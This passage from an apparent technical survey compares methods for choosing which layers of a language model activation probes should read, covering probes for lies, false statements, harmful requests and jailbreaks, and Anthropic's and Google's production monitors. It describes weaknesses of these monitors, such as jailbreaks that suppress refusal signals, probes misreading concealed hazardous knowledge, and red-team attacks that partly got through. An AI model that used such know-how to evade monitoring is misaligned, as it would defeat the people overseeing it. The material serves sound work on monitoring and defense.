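The scores below 0.5 can also be read with the probe's sign reversed, which would turn the deeper layer's 0.31 into 0.69. Read that way, the deeper layer separated wrong answers about hazardous science slightly better than the early one, but in the opposite direction from the lies used for training. For denials of hazardous knowledge, reversal would give 0.86 and 0.87. The upper bounds were also about equal at the two depths or higher at the deeper one.

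The study covers only two depths and includes no significance tests, so small differences between the depths are weak evidence. The reversal is far larger than the difference between depths in most of these comparisons. Someone who compared layers using only ordinary lies would not see the reversal. They would need labelled examples of models hiding hazardous knowledge to discover that the probe's sign is wrong on those examples.

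## Probes for false statements and harmful requests across model sizes

Lies are hard to collect in large numbers because someone must establish what the model was trying to do. False statements and harmful requests are easier to collect, since a database can supply the facts and people have already written many thousands of harmful prompts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used such data to train probes on 20 language models, with up to a million labelled examples each. In seven models of one family, the best single layer for detecting false statements was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, and its advantage over the last layer was smaller in the larger models. A probe for harmful requests can detect either the harm itself or the model's coming refusal, depending on which token is used.

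### Early probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural-network classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activations at each statement's last word. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so a classifier could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. They expected early layers to hold mostly low-level features, so they tried only five layers, from the middle upwards, in each of two 32-layer models. They also tested the classifiers on 245 sentences that one of the models, OPT-6.7b, had written.

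| Layer | Relative depth | Accuracy in OPT-6.7b | Accuracy in LLaMA2-7b | Accuracy on OPT's own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 65.2% | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 71.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% |
| 24 | 0.75 | 68.9% | 76.2% | 61.3% |
| 28 | 0.88 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 64.5% | 71.1% | 61.9% |

The best layer differed between the two models, and in OPT it changed from layer 20 to layer 28 when the model itself had written the sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for this change. The difference in accuracy between those two layers is about eight sentences out of 245, so it may not hold for a new set. In LLaMA2-7b, the best layer was the earliest one they tried, so an earlier layer might have done better.

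In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first looked for the activations that influence whether a model judges a statement to be true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The replacement had a strong effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They concluded that the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, probably represent whether it is true.

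They therefore read the activations at the full stop, in layer 15 of 40. True and false statements separated clearly there, and the results looked similar from the early-middle to the late-middle layers. When they read the last word instead, the main directions sometimes just grouped the statements by that word, such as those ending in "China".

This flat profile came from simple statements. When statements joined two claims with "and", the true ones separated from the false ones only in later layers. Negation caused a more serious problem. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements such as "Paris is in France" was opposite to the direction for statements with "not". The two directions were at right angles deeper in the model and aligned in later layers. A probe trained on plain statements at an early layer could therefore score well in a sweep and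 still classify negated statements backwards. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a probe may detect how closely two terms are associated, as Paris and France are, instead of whether the statement is true.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei wanted to follow a probe's performance from a few dozen labels until more labels stopped helping, but the 26 publicly available safety datasets they examined did not allow this. On the 14 where they could test a classifier that only counts words, it predicted the labels with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B already reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels, and none had enough data to train on more than about 32,000.

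The six datasets consist of minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the text that determines the label. For example, one pair contains a true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and a false one that he served in the Marine Corps. Each false answer is correct for someone else, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label. In the sycophancy dataset, a user states one of these claims and the assistant agrees. The policy dataset pairs the same content with a rule it breaks and a rule it doesn't.

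Anthropic's model Claude wrote pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as a question about printing "twenty pound notes" at home and the same question about "stage money". Two more datasets place these requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply, or inside documents that an AI agent reads.

The harm pairs still contain some word cues. Pairs with "never" only on the harmful side once outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377, out of about 520,000 pairs.

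### How error falls with model size and labels

The 20 models came from five families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Wu and Wei measured probe error, E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error followed

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. The constant A is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. For false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.147 and α was 0.216, so doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest.

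These figures come from a probe that reads all layers, a design Anthropic developed for production monitors. On the other tasks, the same probe and model family gave different constants. The last column applies the formula to the largest model:

| Task | A | α | Effect of doubling the size | Error at 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.054 | 0.412 | × 0.75 | 0.009 |
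| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | × 0.75 | 0.020 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | × 0.88 | 0.041 |
| False statements | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 0.058 |
| Policy violations | 0.129 | 0.162 | × 0.89 | 0.064 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.172 | 0.207 | × 0.87 | 0.071 |

The jailbreak dataset uses largely the same requests as the dataset in the first row, but the probe's error on it is nearly eight times as high in the largest model. Some of the jailbreak wrappers encode the request, for example by replacing letters with digits, so the probe cannot rely on the words that decide the label.

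The second law describes how the error falls as the number of labels grows. The error starts at 0.5, the rate for guessing, and falls towards the value the first law gives for that model. The number of labels needed to cover half this distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large needs half as many. For false statements in Qwen2.5, this number is about 3,400 at one billion parameters and about 1,200 for the 7B model. With 10,000 labels, the law gives the 7B model an error of 0.14.

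Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models of a family and predicting the next one's error. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Many of the errors are below 0.1, so a miss of 0.02 can be a large fraction of the error. The median prediction was off by 19% of the measured error, compared with 26% when assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last.

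The constants also varied a lot between families. Doubling model size multiplied the error on false statements by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. A builder who switches families has to train probes on several of the new family's smaller models first.

### The best layer in seven model sizes

For the layer sweep, Wu and Wei trained a linear probe at every layer of each Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 labelled statements. Each probe read the last token of the prompt, a formatting token that follows the statement.

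| Model | Best layer | Number of layers | Relative depth | Reduction in error from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 | 28 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 | 28 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 | 64 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the error was between 0.40 and 0.48, close to guessing. In every model, it fell until the best layer and rose after it. The relative depth of the best layer did not consistently increase or decrease with model size. For the evaluation awareness probes, by contrast, the best layer was earlier in larger models of the same family.

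Choosing the best layer instead of the last one reduced error by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest, though the benefit did not shrink with every increase in model size. It shrank largely because the larger models had less error to remove. With a million labels, the last-token probe had an error of about 0.26 in the 0.5B model and 0.06 in the 72B model. If these values approximate the best layer's error in the sweep, choosing that layer removed roughly a quarter of the last layer's error in both models.

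This is the most systematic evidence that a fixed range of relative depths can work across model sizes, but it covers one task, one token position and one family of base models. The range also excludes layer 15 of 40, where Marks and Tegmark found true and false statements clearly separated at the full stop, and layer 22 of 80, which Apollo's deception probe used.

Most monitors are used on models that have been further trained as assistants. With 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's error was 13% to 40% lower on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base models. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the best layer is the same in both versions.

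The choice of tokens mattered about as much as the choice of layer. Wu and Wei compared a probe on the last token with one that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 100 labels, the last token alone was better by 0.057 in the 7B model. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights were better by 0.040 in the 7B model and 0.025 in the 32B model, close to the gains from using the best layer instead of the last. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same layer changed the average AUROC by 0.004 or less.

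### One layer compared with all layers

The all-layer probe has many more weights to learn than the single-layer probe (100,352 compared with 3,584 in the 7B model). It did worse when labels were scarce, as expected from Alain and Bengio's warning about memorisation. With 32 labels on the 72B model, its AUROC was 0.28 lower than the single-layer probe's.

The all-layer probe began to score higher at 10,000 labels in the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its advantage was 0.08 in the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. Reading every layer of a large model therefore helps very little on this task, even with abundant data.

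Besides using more layers, the all-layer probe scores every token and takes the maximum of the smoothed scores, while the single-layer probe uses only the last token. Part of the all-layer probe's advantage could come from the additional tokens, since learned weights over 64 positions also improved a single-layer probe.

The all-layer probe does not need additional layers to improve with model size. Larger models usually have more layers, so Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different numbers of parameters. Across the six tasks, the error fell from the smaller to the larger model by almost exactly the amount the size law gives on average.

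### Harmful requests in diffusion models

Research on harmful requests gives less direct evidence about layers. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked response over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the monitor averages one layer's activations over all tokens and applies a linear probe. If the score stays close to the threshold for many steps, a larger probe makes the decision.

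Their results show how much a probe's score can depend on its training data, even when the layer stays the same. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, a linear probe on LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 76.0 using only the final step and 77.2 using the average of all steps. Training the all-step probe on a different dataset, WildGuardMix, lowered its ToxicChat score to 67.8.

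The complete monitor had the same weakness. Its better version scored 90.3 when trained on ToxicChat but at most 75.3 when trained on WildGuardMix. A small language model trained on WildGuardMix to classify the text directly scored 80.4. Someone who compares layers on only one of these datasets would learn little about how well a probe works on the other.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

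A probe for harmful requests can also fail by learning to predict refusal instead of harmfulness. Assistants refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary data could learn either property. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

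They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request. At each position, they found the centres of two groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then measured which centre the exceptions (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) were closer to.

| Exception | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
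|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they grouped by how the model responded. A probe at the later position could therefore miss harmful requests that the model is about to fulfil, which are the most important ones to catch.

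Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions affect the model differently. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if that direction represents harm. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which is the answer a refusal direction should favour.

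They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal recognised 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. However, the harmfulness signal may not survive every attack. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the model starts to answer, and proposes training that links the two more closely.

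Wu and Wei's probe reads the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal, so it may detect refusal rather than harmfulness. This is less of a concern in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. In an assistant, a sweep over layers at that token could select the layer where refusal is easiest to predict. Testing the probe on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses would reveal the problem.

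### Why some profiles are flat and others peaked

Cues in the words can make a profile flat from the start. Suppose a probe averages the activations over all n tokens of a text before the first layer, when each vector depends only on the token itself (ignoring position). Its score is

w · h = (1/n) × Σ w · e(t)

where e(t) is the embedding of token t. Every word contributes a fixed amount, so the probe is a classifier that counts words. If the words reveal the label, this probe can work before the model has done any processing, and later layers have little left to add.

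Minimal pairs prevent this. In the statements "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan", "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", each city and each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no sum of fixed word scores can separate the true statements from the false ones. This is the XOR problem from the worked example with two input bits. The model has to combine the city with the country and recall whether they match, which takes several layers.

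The token position determines how early this information can reach the probe. Before the first layer, the formatting token at the end of a prompt has the same vector for every statement, so a probe on that token can do no better than chance until attention brings in information from the statement. The statement's full stop can receive this information earlier because it doesn't depend on the formatting tokens after it. This may be one reason Marks and Tegmark found clear separation relatively earlier in the model than Wu and Wei's best layers, although Marks and Tegmark also used different models and simpler statements.

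Harder tasks should shift the rise to later layers, as with Marks and Tegmark's statements joined by "and". A probe for encoded jailbreaks should therefore need later layers than one for plain requests, because the model has to decode the text first. Wu and Wei's sweep covered only false statements, so this prediction remains untested.

The last layers prepare the next token, and their activations may vary more in ways unrelated to the label. This could explain why the error rises again after the best layer. A profile that covers only the middle layers can miss both the early fall and the late rise in error, and so look flat.

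A peaked profile can also look flat in large models, because the probes make few errors at every useful layer. AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 at two layers look almost the same on a plot, but the probe with 0.98 ranks twice as many pairs of examples in the wrong order.

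## Production monitors: every layer at Anthropic, one middle layer at Google

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design for probe-based monitors of their own models. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude, because probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini read one layer, halfway through the model. Google DeepMind did not compare layers, and its probes improved mainly through better ways of combining scores across tokens. Reading every layer adds almost no overhead while a monitor runs, but it makes the probe harder to train and interpret.

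### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Anthropic's monitor looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers, because their training data follow a written set of rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they increased compute costs by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this cost with a linear probe on the activations that Claude computes anyway. At token t, the probability of harm is

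p = σ(W · ψₜ + b), with ψₜ = [h₁; h₂; …; h_L]

Here h₁ to h_L are the token's activation vectors at layers 1 to L, and the semicolons mean they are joined end to end into one long vector. A linear probe on that vector is equivalent to one linear probe per layer with their scores added up, except that all the weights are trained together.

The labels apply to whole exchanges between a user and the model, but the probe has to score every token so that it can stop a harmful response midway. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over the last 16 tokens and gave each position a weight proportional to e^z, where z is that average. If z is −3, −3 and 4 at three positions, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. Training then barely penalizes the probe for giving the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

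The researchers tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain weapons information. The probe's training data included no exchanges from these people. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged the exchange. The threshold allowed the probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and the rate was consistently higher when it used fewer. The all-layer probe did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

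This benefit can be consistent with Wu and Wei's results, in which reading all layers of the largest models raised the AUROC by less than 0.005, because such a small difference can matter a great deal at a strict threshold. Suppose 1% of harmless examples score above half of the harmful ones, and none score above the other half. The AUROC is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995, yet a threshold that flags only 0.1% of harmless examples misses half of the harmful ones.

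An earlier Anthropic study found that late layers work well on their own. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that the quality of linear probes on a Claude 3 model stayed high "right up until the final layer". They gave no scores for individual layers, but this finding led them to retrain only the end of the model as a classifier. Retraining just the last layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier that needed a quarter of the model's compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

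The study measured AUROC only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters for a monitor. However, nobody had tried to attack these classifiers directly. The flat profile is consistent with the benefit later found from joining layers, because layers that perform equally well on their own can make different mistakes.

### How two layers can beat the best one

Suppose that the activations along one direction reflect a text's topic at layer 10, and that by layer 20 the model has added 2 to this value if the text is harmful:

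| Text | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 20 minus layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about cooking | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful, about cooking | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless, about chemistry | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful, about chemistry | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **AUROC** | **0.5** | **0.75** | **1** |

At layer 20, the harmless chemistry text scores higher than the harmful cooking text, so no threshold on that score can separate harmful from harmless text. A linear probe on both layers can subtract the topic with a weight of −1 at layer 10 and 1 at layer 20. A sweep that tests one layer at a time would choose layer 20 and discard layer 10, which is useless alone but necessary for a perfect score.

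The same applies to the residual stream in general, because the difference between two neighbouring layers is the update that the later one adds. A linear probe on all layers can weight each update separately, while a probe on layer 20 applies one set of weights to the sum of everything added up to that point. The all-layer probe can also use information that a later layer has removed. Reading all layers increases the usable information but not the mutual information.

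### Running costs and the second stage

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2Ld operations per token for L layers of d activations each. For 46 layers of 4,096 activations, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Probing one layer instead of 46 would reduce the probe's total to 8,192 operations, but the difference is less than 0.005% of what the classifier uses, so saving computation is not a good reason to read a single layer.

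In the complete system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

This stage still uses the probe's score because the probe's mistakes differ from the classifier's. On attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

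Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Outside testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break it. One attack drew detailed answers to most of the eight test questions, but none did so for all eight. These figures are for the probe and classifier together, so only the test with fewer layers measures what the additional layers contribute.

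### Google's single middle layer

Kramár and colleagues built probes that use one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts. Their findings informed the monitors that Google uses in Gemini. They don't explain why they chose a middle layer, and their paper doesn't compare layers, even in the appendices. They list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

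They do give a practical advantage of reading a single layer. They save the activations to disk once and reuse them for every new probe, so each additional layer would increase storage and loading time. With saved activations, they could train probes on machines too small to run Gemini and try many designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tested about 2,500 designs.

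Most of these designs differed in how they combine the tokens of a prompt, which matters most for long prompts. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points above the rest, the request raises the average score by only 0.001. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but gives harmless text many chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged.

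The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines both ideas. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations. The probe then computes a weighted average for every run of 10 consecutive tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and keeps the highest average. An attention probe, one of the alternatives, computes the same kind of weighted average over the whole prompt.

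| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
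| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe's weighted error was nearly as low as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for all of them, although the uncertainty ranges are wide.

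Training data had a similar effect. Adding long prompts fixed the attention probe's main weakness but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Random variation between training runs mattered less. Choosing the best of 100 runs on validation data lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the best design was 3.9 points better than the averaging linear probe. Every probe read the same layer, so it is unknown how much using another layer would have changed these results.

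Google's probes had 3,175 training examples. In Wu and Wei's largest models, an all-layer probe began to do better than a single-layer one at 10,000 labels, so one layer may have suited this smaller amount of data. But the two companies' results can't show which design is better, because their monitors are meant to detect different kinds of harm in different models, and Anthropic's also covers the model's responses.

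### Other tests of combining layers

In three other studies from 2026, probes that combined layers of open-weight models outperformed simpler probes, but in each study something other than combining layers could explain part of the gain.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained a detector called SIREN on 236,528 harmful and harmless texts. They first trained a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept only the activations with the largest weights. They then multiplied each layer's remaining activations by

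α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. The best layer gets a factor of 1 and the worst a factor of 0. If the lowest score is 70 and the highest 79, a layer that scores 75 gets 0.56. A small neural network makes the final decision from all the remaining activations.

In Qwen3-4B, probes on single layers reached their highest average F1, about 79%, in the middle layers. SIREN scored about 8 points higher, but its final classifier is a neural network with several layers of its own, while the single-layer probes were linear. The gain could therefore come from combining layers, from the stronger classifier, or from both. Training the same kind of network on the best single layer would separate the two effects, but Jiao and colleagues report no such test. Weighting the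 layers by their scores, instead of treating them equally, added 1.3 points on average in each of two smaller models. Selecting activations also kept the classifier small. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, about 13% of the activations gave practically the same score as all of them.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict from the activations at the first token of a response whether the whole response will be harmful. It also selects activations at every layer, averages those that behave similarly, and passes the result to a small neural network. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a mean F1 of 73.1 over five datasets, compared with 59.9 for the best single layer and 60.9 for the last layer.

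Oddly, the best layer did worse than the last one. If Wang and colleagues selected it on validation data, as they did their other settings, the likely reason is that they had too few examples. One of the five datasets had 428 labelled responses, and a tenth of them, about 43, were for validation. A single response then changes the accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, so a layer can rank first among the 32 by luck. A method that combines layers depends less on choosing the right one.

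The small datasets also weaken the evidence for the method's other steps. On the same dataset, reducing 92,160 activations to 648 numbers raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.1%. Four fifths of the responses were used for training, so this gain comes from about four responses at most.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes that learn which tokens and which layers to rely on. Instead of joining the layers end to end, the probes summarise the tokens of each layer in one vector and then combine these vectors into a single one. On ToxicChat, they compared three ways of doing this in Llama 3.2 3B:

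| Method of combining tokens and layers | Weights to learn | F1, trained on ToxicChat | F1, trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as the average | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Learned weighted average | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Small attention network | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The three methods' scores differ by up to 11 points even with matching training data, so reading every layer, as all three do, does not by itself ensure a high score. In the cooking and chemistry example, any weighted average of the two layers would fail because it cannot subtract. It would always give the harmless chemistry text 5 and the harmful cooking text at most 3. Meyoyan and Del Corro don't compare these probes with a single-layer probe, so their results don't show how much the additional layers contribute.

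The last column shows that reading every layer doesn't protect a probe from a change of data. When trained on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat, the most flexible method lost almost 12 points and the simplest lost 20.

### What combining layers costs

In the 46-layer example, joining all the layers gives a linear probe about 188,000 weights instead of 4,096, so training it takes more labels, as Wu and Wei's results showed.

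Storage grows by the same factor. At two bytes per number, the activations of a one-million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes for one layer with 4,096 activations per token, and 377 gigabytes for 46 layers. Cunningham and colleagues avoided storing them by running the language model again during training, which they found faster than moving the data to and from storage. They reduced the extra computation by training several probes on the same fresh activations. But every round of experiments then needs hardware that can run the full model. Storing activations also creates a privacy risk. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that they can contain sensitive information from users' prompts.

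More elaborate probes can also slow the model down. The base time was 26 milliseconds per prompt. Meyoyan and Del Corro's learned weighted average raised it to 31 milliseconds, and their attention network raised it to 40. Running a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters before the main model raised it to 100.

An all-layer probe is also harder to interpret, because a layer's weights don't show what that layer contributes alone. In the cooking and chemistry example, layer 10 gets a weight of −1, which could be mistaken for a sign of harmlessness, although the layer's value is unrelated to harm. In practice, neighbouring layers share most of their content, so many different sets of weights can give nearly the same scores.

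Learned layer weights that change with the input have a similar problem. In a 28-layer model, Meyoyan and Del Corro's learned average put most weight on layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts and mainly on the last two layers for harmless ones. But when the probe mistook toxic prompts for harmless ones, the weights followed the harmless pattern. The weights therefore follow the probe's decision and don't reliably show where the model represents toxicity.

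Combining layers does most to remove the need to choose one when a builder has many labelled examples that resemble real traffic, because training can then set each layer's weight. SIREN and ForeSight avoid picking a single layer, but they still train and score a probe at every layer to set their factors, so they need the same labelled data as a layer sweep. If those data contain the wrong kind of example, probes at every layer can make the same error. For example, the probes of Moustafa and colleagues ranked denials of hazardous knowledge the wrong way round at both depths, so adding their scores would probably have kept the error.

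## Rules for choosing a layer, tested against these cases

Builders who monitor a single layer usually choose one at a fixed fraction of the model's depth or compare layers in a sweep on labelled data. Researchers have also proposed choosing it by how far apart the classes lie, how compressed the activations are, or how much the model's behaviour depends on the layer. The sweep has the best record of these rules, but it overstates how good the chosen layer is and often ends in a tie. No measure of compression has yet picked a better layer for a safety probe than a fixed depth would.

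| Rule | Needs labels | Layer it leads to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relative depth | No | The same fraction of the depth in every model | The best fraction changes with the model and the task |
| Labelled sweep | Yes | The one with the highest score on examples held back from training | The winning score is partly luck |
| Class separation | Yes | The one where the class averages lie farthest apart relative to the spread | It counts spread that a probe can ignore |
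| Settled direction | Yes | The first one after the class direction stops rotating | Other layers at the same depth do as well |
| Entropy or invariance | No | The one with the lowest (or highest) value | The best measure and its sign differ between studies |
| Causal test | Yes | The one where removing a direction changes behaviour most | A probe often reads better at another layer |

### A fixed relative depth

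To use this rule, a builder multiplies the number of layers by a fraction such as 0.5 and rounds the result. The rule needs no data, and nobody can tune it to make a result look better. Wu and Wei's sweep for false statements is the best evidence in its favour. In all seven Qwen2.5 models, the layer at 70% of the depth was no more than a tenth of the model's depth away from the best layer.

The rule does much worse across model families and tasks. *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (2022) grouped the uses of ambiguous words by meaning. It first used layers from a list that other researchers had compiled by testing on machine translation evaluation. When it tried every layer, the best was layer 10 in RoBERTa-large and layer 21 in BERT-large. Although both models have 24 layers and similar architectures, the best relative depths were 0.42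 and 0.88.

The best depth can also vary with the kind of statement, even within one model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell true statements from false ones. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements that require counting how many of five cities are in a given country, they became accurate only in much later layers. A layer that works for detecting false facts may therefore be too early for detecting false calculations.

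### A labelled sweep

A sweep avoids this problem by measuring every layer on the task itself. Bajwa and Poesio did this with little compute by using difference-of-means probes, which need no iterative training, and plotted a logistic regression probe alongside as a check. They kept both texts of a pair in the same cross-validation fold, so no probe was tested on a near copy of a text it had trained on.

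*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tried every layer of five models with four ways of combining tokens and three strengths of the penalty on large weights, and chose the best combination for each model by cross-validation. On 152 separate examples, the chosen probes were right 72 to 77% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right about half the time.

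The separate examples matter because a sweep reports the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a model has 32 layers, a probe at each one has a true accuracy of 0.90, and the builder scores them on 200 validation examples. The standard error of each score is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021

On average, the highest of 32 independent scores is about two standard errors above the true value, or about 0.94. The builder would report a 4-point gain that doesn't exist.

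Real layers make many of the same mistakes, because each one passes most of its content to the next. This shrinks the excess. If the errors of every two layers have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Trying more options increases it again:

| Options compared | Correlation of their errors | Expected top score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
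| 32 layers | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 32 layers | 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 384 combinations of layer, token rule and penalty | 0 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

When all the layers are equally good, choosing the one that scored highest by chance only inflates the reported score. When one layer is better, noise can hide it. If one of the 32 layers has a true accuracy of 0.92 and the rest stay at 0.90, the better layer scores highest only about one time in seven if the layers' errors are independent. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the standard error.

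Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring its performance on another corrects the inflated score. But fresh examples from the same source don't show how well the probe will do on other kinds of behaviour, as the two Qwen3 probes of Casademunt and colleagues illustrate.

### Ties between layers

On an easy task, many layers score almost the same, so a sweep across layers doesn't identify a clear best one. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this in small models that track how deeply brackets are nested in a string. In every architecture, probes for nesting depth reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the software broke ties.

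The choice of layer affected later results. In a four-layer version of Mamba, the best layer was the third in some training runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 12 to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. Averaging over the runs would have made this difference look like natural variation between models, but it came from the tie-break.

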